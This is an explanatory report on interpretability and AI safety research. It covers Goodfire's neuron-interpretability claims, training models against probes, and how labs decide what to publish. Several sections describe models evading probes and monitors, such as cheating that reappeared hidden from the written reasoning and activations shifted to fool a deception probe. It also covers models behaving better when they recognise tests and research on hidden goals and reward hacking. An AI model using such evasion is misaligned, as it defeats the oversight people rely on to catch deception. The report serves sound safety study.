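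The warmest reactions came from outside interpretability. Ball suggested that the day of publication might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, though he wrote in his longer account that Cammarata might be wrong about the breakthrough or what it means. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Sam Altman, Cammarata's former boss at OpenAI, said he was very happy to see it. Evžen Wybitul, another commentator, noticed that many of the people praising the essay were OpenAI staff who didn't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine.

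Mowshowitz thinks the essay contains important news about how models form and makes some useful tasks look easier, but he doesn't think interpretability is close to being solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, responded with a parable. Mowshowitz interprets it as a sign that Yudkowsky now considers the danger slightly lower, while IBTimes UK took it as a rejection of the essay's conclusions. In South Africa, Steven Boykey Sidley of Rhodes University urged caution because other scientists hadn't reviewed the work. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) likewise reported that local experts called the findings unverified.

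Goodfire has a financial interest in the claim, since its platform is worth more if interpretability works on large models. But the essay isn't obviously marketing. Goodfire spent two years promoting sparse autoencoders, and in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, its chief executive, Eric Ho, presented them as a way to resolve superposition. Cammarata argues that superposition was mostly a misreading, which makes much of that work look less necessary.

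### Evidence from other researchers

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of Cammarata's audits. Several groups have done related work, though, and it gives him partial support.

The most favourable study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), came out nine months before the essay. Two of the four researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, founded the nonprofit Transluce. The study compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as units for tracing a model's computations, and found that a researcher didn't need more neurons than features to account for what the model did. This undermines a main reason for training a sparse autoencoder as a second network. It doesn't establish that each neuron in a circuit has one clear meaning, so even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret.

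An older study of the same image model that Cammarata reinterpreted favours the rival view. Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers. The autoencoders revealed detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Gorton later worked at Goodfire. Her results and Cammarata's could both be right, because a neuron with one broad function may still contain narrower parts worth separating.

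*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, November 2026) tested whether a model represents an abstract pattern separately from the subject it applies to. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million neurons, Nordfors found a set of neurons associated with tipping points. He set them to zero and asked the model to name the pattern and the subject of a text about politics. The model no longer named a tipping point but still identified political science. Zeroing the politics neurons had the opposite effect, and zeroing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

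Each of these sets contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, and most of the neurons contributed to several patterns. This supports Nanda's point about combinations. Someone looking for the concept of a tipping point in this model would need tens of thousands of neurons, and the label on any one of them might not mention it. The result isn't a replication of Cammarata's work, and it doesn't quite contradict that work, because a neuron for V shapes can help a network recognise both cats and cars while detecting only one thing. Nordfors released the sets of neurons, the texts and the code for the demonstrations, so others can repeat them, but he hasn't described how he found the neurons. The demonstrations cover only 14 texts.

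### Comparison with a frontier lab and a university group

Anthropic used interpretability when it tested its model Claude Mythos. Its researchers gave the model tempting opportunities to cheat, such as a chance to hack the system that graded its work. The model behaved suspiciously well, and they wondered whether this was because it had recognised a test. They trained a linear probe to detect this recognition and ran it during the experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe detected awareness of being tested 8–17% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed the signal to see whether the model would behave differently.

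A probe gave Anthropic a measurement that could change how much it trusted its own safety tests, without anyone having to understand individual neurons. The measurement required access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't repeat it or check whether the probe had learned something else, such as the artificial style of test questions. Goodfire has worked on the same problem. In May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom reported that models appear safer in tests when they write that they are being tested.

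*Signal in the Noise*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines whether the odd combinations of meanings inside models are random, a question much closer to Cammarata's. Bofan Gong, Shiyang Lai and colleagues, including academics at the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, used sparse autoencoders on two small open models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings whose directions overlapped. Some of these pairs appeared in both models. The researchers used the shared pairs to design prompt changes that shifted the predictions of much larger Llama and Gemma models in the expected direction.

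Gong and colleagues agree with Cammarata that the combinations aren't arbitrary, but they describe the associations as "not-fully-intelligible". A network might therefore have a consistent structure that doesn't match concepts people recognise. Their result also matters for security, because an attacker could look for strange associations in a small public model and use them against a larger one without access to its internals.

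| | Goodfire: Cammarata's essay | Anthropic: test-awareness probe | University: Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do most neurons have one understandable job? | Does the model behave well because it recognises a test? | Are combinations of unrelated meanings random? |
| Models | InceptionV1, GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-32B, Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos | Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, then larger Llama and Gemma models |
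| Main result | About 70% of sampled GPT-2 XL neurons and 90% of Qwen3-32B poles have one main meaning or job | The probe detected test awareness 8–17% of the time | Some combinations recur across models and affect larger ones |
| What others can check | The models' weights and individual examples; the percentages also need the sample and the scoring rules | The published figures, but not the activations behind them | The models' weights, and a paper that conference reviewers assessed |

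Cammarata's claim is the broadest of these, and in principle outsiders can test it because he used open models. For example, anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can check how neuron 4e:55 responds to a picture of a pool table. Anthropic's result is narrower but concerns a model that people use. Gong and colleagues had to start with models hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3-32B.

Checks between institutions work best when the first one publishes its method as well as its conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic researchers described circuit tracing, a way to follow how features lead to one another and finally to an answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how the company tried the method within months on a mechanism that researchers already understood. To test the 90% figure in a similar way, another group would need a random sample of poles from Qwen3-32B,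 explanations written before the test, and judges who didn't know which text each pole was supposed to respond to.

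## Should a company sell interpretability as a training tool?

Goodfire wants to use interpretability both to examine models after training and to choose what they learn during it. It calls the second use "intentional design", and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Some AI safety researchers objected. They hope interpretability will catch a model that has learned to hide its faults from every other test, and they worry that it will stop working if developers train models to pass its checks.

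### How intentional design works

McGrath gives the example of a text in which the writer does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Developers usually have to accept both changes or neither.

The first step in separating them is to split the model's activity into parts with recognisable meanings, for example with a sparse autoencoder. The second is to predict how the text would change those parts. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how the model should change to fit each example better. Along the way it produces a gradient *g* for each word, which shows how the example pushes on the activations there. If a feature has direction *d* and is active with strength *f*, then this quantity, averaged over the words, estimates how much the example would affect it:

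*f* × (*d·g*)

In McGrath's example, training would strengthen the features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also an unintended one for phrases beginning with "So".

The third step is to change the training so that the model learns the arithmetic but not the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work for long. The data still favours pirate speech, so the model finds another way to produce it, perhaps in a later layer. McGrath calls this "fighting" backpropagation and prefers methods that remove the reason to learn the unwanted behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares four such methods.

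| Method | What the developer changes | How it would apply to the pirate text |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training examples | Remove the examples or words with the most pirate speech |
| Inoculation prompting | The instructions that come with each example | Ask for pirate speech during training, then drop the request |
| Activation steering | The model's activations during training | Turn up the pirate direction, then stop after training |
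| Reward shaping | The score that training tries to raise | Subtract points for pirate speech |

Inoculation prompting sounds backwards, but a model that has been told to talk like a pirate has less to learn from an example that does. Reward shaping is easier to see in the mathematics. In the standard theory, the best possible result of training gives an answer *y* to a question *x* with probability

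*p*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p₀*(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/*β*)

where *p₀* is the original model's probability, *r* is the reward and *β* controls how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour. If pirate speech earns one extra point and *β* is 1, training multiplies the odds of a pirate answer by about 2.7. Subtracting the point cancels the effect.

In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applied the idea to the whole of Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 answer pairs used in training Ai2's Olmo models. Goodfire's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what a model learned from the data (R² = 0.9). They showed that the data made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction, more likely to invent web links on sensitive topics, and more likely to flatter people who submitted nonsensical physics. Goodfire could prevent the first problem but only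 reduced the other two.

It also ran a test with a known answer by adding references to goblins to the training data for only 5% of the prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, even on unrelated subjects, and Goodfire used its method to find the cause and remove the effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that filtering out individual words worked less reliably for broad traits, such as cheerfulness, than the other three methods did.

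Data filtering is the mildest form of intentional design because the model never receives a score from the interpretability tool. Most of the dispute is about methods that do give the model such a score.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first demonstration was of this stronger kind. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes and reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to hallucinate less. In reinforcement learning, a model's responses are scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

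The difficulty was getting the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could check each factual claim with a web search, but doing this for the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. The researchers instead had Gemini label a set of claims and corrections once, and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Scoring the same 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800. (Goodfire's own web summary puts the whole run of about 360 steps at roughly $2,500.)

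One probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text that the learning model generated. They didn't read the learning model's own activations.

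The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction came from running the probes alongside the model after training. For every 100 hallucinations from the original Gemma, the trained model on its own produced about 90. Inserting corrections into each answer as the model wrote it lowered the number to about 55, because the model built fewer new errors on old ones. The corrections and retractions also resolved about 13 of the remaining hallucinations, which left 42. These figures depend on generating 32 possible corrections each time and using the probes to pick the best. With the detection probes and inserted corrections, even the untrained Gemma had roughly 30% fewer hallucinations. A customer who used only the trained model would get a reduction of about 10%.

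Prasad and colleagues found that Gemma made about as many factual claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Its results on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

They also checked whether the probes still worked after training. The reward probes picked successful corrections about as often when run on the trained model's own activations as when run on the frozen copy's. This is direct evidence that training hadn't ruined them, though from a single training run. The hallucination-detection probes, which weren't used in the reward, detected 56% of hallucinations in the trained model, and 85% of their flags were correct.

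Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a systematic error in its fact-checking could have affected both. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand to reduce this risk. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, McGrath says that when they trained too hard, the model became incoherent before the probes failed.

### Losing an independent check

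A measure can stop working once it becomes a target. A model can lower a probe's score just by shifting its activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weights. If developers backpropagate through a deception probe, the gradients specify exactly how to do this. The model might then lie exactly as before while the probe reads "honest". McGrath agrees that training this way is an "extremely bad idea".

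Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against such detectors "the most forbidden technique". Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, describes in the interview an OpenAI experiment that shows why. OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Cheating fell at first, but with more training it came back, and it was harder to catch because the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning.

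Critics of Goodfire argue that training on a model's activations is riskier than training on its answers because it leaves developers with fewer ways to check the model. A developer who trains on answers can still check the model's reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. But after training on the activations, finding no sign of dishonesty in them might mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to hide its dishonesty. For this reason, Amodei of Anthropic has proposed keeping interpretability as a "test set", used to evaluate models but not to train them.

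The hallucination experiment had a second check because Gemini could look up whether a claim was true, but a search can't show whether a model intends to deceive its developer.

### Goodfire's reply

Goodfire argues that its method is structured differently from the ones that failed. Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the model being trained can't raise its score by changing its own activations. It can do so only through its text, either by writing better corrections or by writing something that fools the probe. In the experiment, writing better corrections turned out to be easier. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on its website, calls this "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training could change the result.

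The argument is convincing for hallucinations and much weaker for deception. A frozen copy processes only the text, so a model rewarded for appearing honest to that copy might learn to write more convincing lies. Balsam himself said in the interview that he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that there might be some purposes nobody should ever use them for.

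McGrath also suggests using separate tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a final test can use slow, thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. He acknowledges that if all the tools depend on the same assumption about how models store concepts, training against one could make the others less reliable too.

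### Nanda's case for the research

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the taboo on training with model internals is a mistake. He points out that such training is a normal area of safety research, and that he, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the nonprofit FAR.AI have all worked on it. Some of what developers want may be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being watched.

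Nanda argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so whether activations need special protection is a question for experiments. He also doubts that training on interpretability tools would sacrifice much of a test set yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Interpretability also includes many tools, and training might break a simple probe without breaking a more complicated one.

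Nanda is more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes than about those who freeze it, because retraining could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. A frozen probe might fail, but he expects researchers could probably train a new one afterwards.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen, tested training against a frozen probe and against one updated after every training step. In both cases the researchers ran backpropagation through the probe, which Goodfire avoids. With the frozen probe, the models quickly learned to produce activations that the probe classified as safe, but they still gave harmful answers. With the updated probe, harmful answers became much less common, and in a separate test a model lied less. A newly trained probe could then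 detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as it could in the original models.

This is evidence against Nanda's particular worry and against McGrath's blanket warning about training through a probe, although the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters. Oddly, the trained models rarely refused harmful requests but often reinterpreted them. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

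Other results are less reassuring. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models can learn to evade probes used as penalties, though better design makes the penalties more effective. McGrath says that FAR.AI, which published a study days after Goodfire's, also found that models learned to hide from probes in some setups, and that probe quality mattered a great deal.

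Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more theoretical case for connecting interpretability to the reward in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion. He thinks this could be very helpful for safety in some kinds of AI, and compares it to human compassion. He takes no position on Goodfire or on language models.

The scientific case for this research is strong, and critics accept much of it. One of the sharpest wrote that he was substantially in favour of people measuring these effects, but didn't think that Goodfire, with its commercial focus, was the best organisation to do it.

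### What Goodfire plans to sell

McGrath has said that he would endorse using these techniques in a frontier training run only with a strong solution to the problem of keeping training and test tools separate. He has also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence. When a critic asked whether frontier labs would be among Goodfire's main customers, he said it was highly unlikely and called them "terrible customers".

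His reasons were commercial. There are only a few frontier labs, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. At that price, a lab would have a strong incentive to build the technique itself, since training models is what it does best. Goodfire would also struggle to fit a new method into a lab's training system without revealing how it worked.

But McGrath did not rule out selling to frontier labs. Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools, which he considers almost certainly harmless, or techniques for reducing hallucinations or controlling what a model learns from preference data. It would also want to be able to supply stronger techniques if they ever met his standard for safety, since he noted that an alignment technique is worthless unless someone uses it when it matters.

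If a lab bought Goodfire, it would have exclusive rights and no need to negotiate over secrets, which would remove most of the obstacles he listed. The critic raised this possibility at the time, and OpenAI has discussed buying the company.

McGrath also agreed that intentional design is one of several directions for Goodfire and isn't crucial to its profits. The company's publicity gives it more prominence. The headline of Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement on PR Newswire says the funding is "to Design Models with Interpretability", and *Our Series B* lists intentional design first among the two main uses of its platform. Goodfire now sells Silico as "the first platform for intentional model design". A year earlier, SVDaily had reported plans for "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers".

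These statements can be consistent, because Goodfire uses the term "intentional design" broadly. *Our Series B* counts monitors that run after training as intentional design, and *Predictive Data Debugging* includes simply removing bad examples. In early 2026, Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire still relied mostly on traditional training techniques to adapt customers' models, and that it hoped to use more intentional design over time. Its customers were in the life sciences, finance, government and other sectors. Helping a hospital reduce false statements from a small model poses little risk to plans for testing frontier models.

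Goodfire still has a reason to sell stronger methods before anyone knows whether they are safe. Its investors need it to grow many times over, and frontier labs spend the most on training. Customers will pay for fewer hallucinations this month, but if the training makes interpretability less reliable as a test, that might not matter until a much more capable model arrives. The customer would bear only part of the harm, and the rest would fall on everyone else who relied on the test.

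Balsam answers that Goodfire also sells monitors, so destroying the ability to monitor models would destroy part of its own business. This incentive is real, but it works best for failures that customers notice. Customers will find false statements in a model's answers if a hallucination monitor stops working. A broken deception monitor, however, may give the same readings it would give for an honest model, so the customer could remain satisfied.

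Nanda thinks frontier labs are unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their training systems would be a lot of trouble. Others who have discussed this with him disagree, and one estimated that the changes would take at most a few days. If that is right, the main protection is the judgement of the labs and their suppliers. Goodfire has also published its recipe for the hallucination experiment, so any lab can try it without buying anything.

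### What evidence would decide the matter

The most useful test would be an auditing game, the kind of evidence McGrath says he would want before anyone used these methods on a frontier model. One team trains a model with a hidden fault, such as a secret goal, and another team tries to find it with interpretability tools. To test intentional design, the first team would make two versions of the model, one with the method and one without. If the auditors found the fault less often in the version made with the method, the teams would have to check that the fault was still there, since the method might have removed it. If it was still there, the method would be damaging the check that critics want to protect.

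The comparison needs the second version because probes can get worse for ordinary reasons. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a frozen probe while a model trained on coding problems. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, although the probe was not part of the reward. A newly fitted probe scored 0.792, recovering about half the loss. Someone who saw only the first two scores in an intentional design experiment might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to evade the probe.

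Goodfire's check on its reward probes would be more convincing if it held up over many training runs, in larger models and with tools not used in the training. To test the hardest and most important cases, researchers would need to plant deception that they could verify independently, reward a model for appearing honest to a probe, and then find out whether it had stopped deceiving or become better at it.

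FAR.AI and university groups can do much of this research with open models, and they don't have a product that depends on the answer. Only frontier labs can repeat it on their largest models. A good result for hallucinations would support selling the method for that purpose, but it wouldn't justify using it on deception.

Whether Goodfire should sell interpretability as a training tool also depends on what it does while the evidence is incomplete. McGrath has set a demanding condition for using a technique in frontier training, but Goodfire itself would decide whether the technique had met it. The company could make this promise easier to trust by naming an outside group to run the auditing games, and by writing into its contracts that frontier labs can't train with a method until the method has passed them.

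## What gets published, and what is kept private?

Safety companies and frontier labs can usually decide what to publish and when. Goodfire, for example, didn't have to publish the recipe for its hallucination experiment. University researchers can also withhold their work, but those who publish nothing will struggle to get a job or a grant.

### Where the work appears

Academic AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where a few reviewers read each paper and recommend whether to accept it. Many also post a preprint, a version that nobody has reviewed yet. Frontier labs and safety companies do both, but also post a lot of research on their own websites, where their staff decide what is good enough to publish.

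In 2026 a group of researchers started a journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because they thought no existing channel suited the field. According to Alignment Journal, traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the field. Conferences are faster, but their reviewers are rushed and tend to favour short-term gains in performance. Workshops have weak quality filters and do little for an academic career. Online posts appear at once, but few get careful expert criticism. The founders are promoting an alternative, so they have a reason to stress these faults.

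Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is meant for research notes and early findings that don't warrant full publication, though it also links to full papers. Goodfire's *Research* page is similarly mixed. Of its 36 items up to June 2026, 10 were link posts to work hosted elsewhere, and most of the rest were articles on Goodfire's own site. When Goodfire cites one of these articles, it puts "Goodfire Research" where a journal's name would go.

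Apollo Research publishes papers and short research notes, but its findings also appear in developers' system cards, which is unusual. It listed 16 such sets of findings between August 2024 and July 2026, 12 of them in OpenAI's cards. The developer publishes the card, normally when it releases the model, so Apollo doesn't control the timing.

The table shows ten outputs from 2025 and 2026. "Unclear" means the listing doesn't mention a review or release, but there may have been one.

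| Organisation | Output | Channel | Peer review | Code, data or models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Sparse autoencoders for two Llama models (January 2025) | Company blog | Unclear | The trained autoencoders |
| Goodfire | *Painting With Concepts* (May 2025) | Company website | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire | *Why Larger Models Learn More* (June 2026) | Link to work hosted elsewhere | Unclear | Unclear |
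| Apollo | *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment*, with OpenAI (September 2025) | Preprint and both companies' blogs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo | Findings on Meta's model Muse Spark (May 2026) | Meta's system card | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo | *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (July 2026) | Paper | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Petri, a tool for automated audits (October 2025) | Team blog | Unclear | The tool, as open source |
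| Anthropic | *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) | Team blog | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | AuditBench (March 2026) | Team blog | Unclear | 56 models with hidden behaviours |
| University: Gong and colleagues | *Signal in the Noise* (2026) | Conference (ICLR) | Yes | Unclear |

This sample is far too small to show how often each kind of institution submits work for review or releases its code. It includes only one university paper, and the other nine items were chosen to illustrate different channels, not at random. Even a random sample of three would prove little, because if 63% of an organisation's outputs went through peer review, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the three had been reviewed (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

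In the sample, Anthropic gives outsiders tools and models they can use to check its methods, but keeps Claude's weights private. Goodfire has also released research tools, and the *Goodfire* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, includes a dataset of recorded activations. To compare the institutions properly, someone would have to follow every item on each list to its final version and try to run the code.

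### What researchers gain

Papers are the main evidence of a university researcher's work. Doctoral students need them to get academic jobs, and professors need them to get grants. Formal publication counts for more than a blog post, so Alignment Journal plans to give each article a permanent identifier of the kind universities expect. Academics therefore have a strong incentive to publish, but also to divide their work into pieces that reviewers will accept.

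A frontier lab doesn't depend on papers for income. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a lab attract talented staff and customers. Publishing can also give a lab influence over policy, because other developers and governments that adopt its tests partly adopt its view of which dangers matter.

Safety companies need to impress customers, recruits and investors, often with the same work. Goodfire's *Blog* carries funding announcements, partnerships and technical lessons. In autumn 2025, Goodfire researchers gave three guest lectures in a Stanford course on interpretability, and the company put the recordings online. *Stanford Guest Lectures* explains that some of Goodfire's main research directions had barely been described in public before. The recordings help students and other researchers, and they introduce Goodfire to people it may want to hire.

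Apollo also seeks influence with governments. Apollo Research's *Our blog* reports that its chief executive, Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting less effective. A company with no published research would have had trouble getting that invitation. The company's home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, presents its scientific papers alongside Watcher and praise from OpenAI's chief scientist.

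These incentives favour results that make the company look capable. Safety companies have less to gain from publishing failed experiments, but they sometimes publish them anyway. For example, Apollo published a research note reporting that its "precursor" tests, meant to give an early indication of scheming ability, poorly predicted results on its main scheming tests. The note was useful to anyone planning to rely on similar tests, and it probably made Apollo's other results more credible.

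### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

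Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that one current DeepMind researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" for general use now. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models that became Google's main competition.

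A six-month embargo is long in AI, but it only delays a paper, and the report also described research that DeepMind had held back because of its results. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions results in which Google's own models did worse, as well as research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such results could mislead readers even if every published paper were accurate. If a lab tested ten safeguards and published only the five that worked, its published record would suggest that its safeguards always work.

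DeepMind said at the time that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field. It has continued to publish some safety work with obvious commercial value, such as its 2026 paper on the probes it built for Gemini. The rules therefore don't keep all such research private, but outsiders can't tell what share of it DeepMind publishes.

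The restrictions may have made it harder to keep staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, which the company's researchers think weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

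The timing is weak evidence because the comparison starts two years before the rules became public. Staff who spoke to Nolan also blamed rivals' pay, low morale and the shift towards building products. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of these companies publishes everything, so the researchers probably didn't leave mainly to publish more freely.

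### Commercial value and customers' secrets

Competition is the simplest reason for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help a rival. They add that writing a paper takes time a company may prefer to spend on something else. This probably matters a good deal in a small company, where the person who would write the paper may also be needed to fix a customer's problem.

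Some of the information a commercial safety company keeps private belongs to its customers. In a 2023 account of its security, Apollo Research said that everyone involved in a collaboration should be covered by a non-disclosure agreement. It described software that would hide the developer's identity from Apollo's own engineers, who would see only "model 1". For tests that needed access to a model's internals, Apollo was willing to work in a guarded room at the developer's offices, on computers with no outside connection. It could also give the developer some of its tests to run in-house.

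Precautions like these can get an evaluator access it wouldn't otherwise have. They also make the results harder to check, since another researcher can't repeat a test without access to the same model and, in some cases, the same room. A contract may also let the developer remove details before publication. Apollo said that a leak of a lab's secrets could threaten Apollo's own existence as well as harm the lab.

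### The danger of spreading harmful knowledge

Some research could do harm no matter who publishes it. A paper on a new jailbreak helps developers block it, but also helps people who want to use it. In its 2023 policy, Apollo also warned that an insight into how AI works might speed up AI progress without making AI correspondingly safer.

Apollo Research uses what it calls differential publishing, choosing an audience for each project. A project can be public, private (open to all staff and perhaps some outsiders) or secret (open only to named people). Every new project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. Apollo said it would actively try to publish everything it considered safe. By default, the director, Hobbhahn, set the level after consulting whoever proposed the project. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*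 (2025) kept secrecy as the default and added that Apollo redacts sensitive information from what it publishes.

Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from Ember before releasing it. Customers couldn't turn these features up, but safety researchers could ask to study them, according to McGrath in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. This protects the public better than an open release, but it lets Goodfire decide who may check its work.

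In December 2026 two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The announcement gave others a reason to move to newer standards, which the findings don't affect, without explaining how to carry out an attack.

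Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to be continuing it because they think adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. The case for secrecy is unusually strong here, because the harm is specific and other organisations can protect themselves before the details are published. Deciding whether to publish a general insight into how neural networks learn is much harder, because it might help safety and capabilities equally and has no date after which it becomes harmless.

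### Conjecture's policy of 2022

In July 2022, Conjecture, one of the first companies founded to do alignment research, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a set of rules for handling infohazards, or information that could cause harm if it spreads. The policy focused on information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence, and explicitly excluded anything that was merely embarrassing or bad for the company's reputation.

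Conjecture's infohazard policy gave examples of information to keep private, including code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. Another example was Conjecture's interest in a technique someone else had already published, because revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique. The policy required any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities to start as secret.

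Conjecture used a calculation to justify limiting each secret to a small group. If each of *n* people keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance that nothing leaks is *pⁿ*. For people who are each 95% reliable, that chance is about 21% with 30 people (0.95³⁰) and about 77% with five. The policy therefore required a written list of everyone who knew each secret, and staff were to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible.

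Conjecture could move a project from secret to private only if all the project's members and its coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, agreed. Making it public required the members to agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders, and named the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as two of the candidates. It would dismiss anyone who intentionally leaked a secret, including senior managers. It expected staff to admit, if asked, that they were keeping secrets under a policy.

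Publishing the rules let outsiders hold Conjecture to them, and Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar ones. A year later, Apollo's policy used the same three levels. Conjecture's rules explained who would make each decision in much more detail than how to make it. Apart from five examples, they gave little guidance on how dangerous an idea had to be before it was restricted.

The rules also did little to separate danger from commercial value as reasons for secrecy. A method for training networks faster might accelerate a dangerous technology, but it would also be worth a lot of money to the company that kept it secret. Outsiders had a say only when Conjecture wanted to publish something, so they could not object that a secret project was harmless or was being kept for profit. Companies could address this by reporting how many projects they withhold for each of the three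 reasons. Conjecture's policy would have ruled that out, since the company wanted to keep even the number of secret projects from staff who didn't need to know it.

### Can public criticism replace peer review?

Public criticism can work quickly. Nanda and others criticised Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, and a revision clarified one example after 15 days. Conference reviews normally take months, and few papers get a reviewer as well qualified as Nanda.

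Critics couldn't check the essay's 90% figure without the sample and the scoring rules. A conference reviewer could have recommended rejecting the paper until it included them, but online critics can only ask for them, and by then the headline has spread. Online critics also choose what to read. The essay was famous within days, but a post about a less exciting result may get no expert criticism, and readers may take the silence for approval.

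Peer review guarantees that someone reads the paper, but reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, and readers often learn only that the paper was accepted. Alignment Journal plans to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each article, in which a reviewer describes its strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. It also intends to pay reviewers, most likely $500–2,000 each. A trial for a 2025 conference cost about $850 per paper, and the journal considers an average of about $3,000 reasonable. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing all 34 items on Goodfire's research page from January 2025 to June 2026 would cost about $102,000, less than 0.1% of what the company raised in February 2026. Finding enough qualified reviewers who don't work for Goodfire or a competitor is probably harder than paying them.

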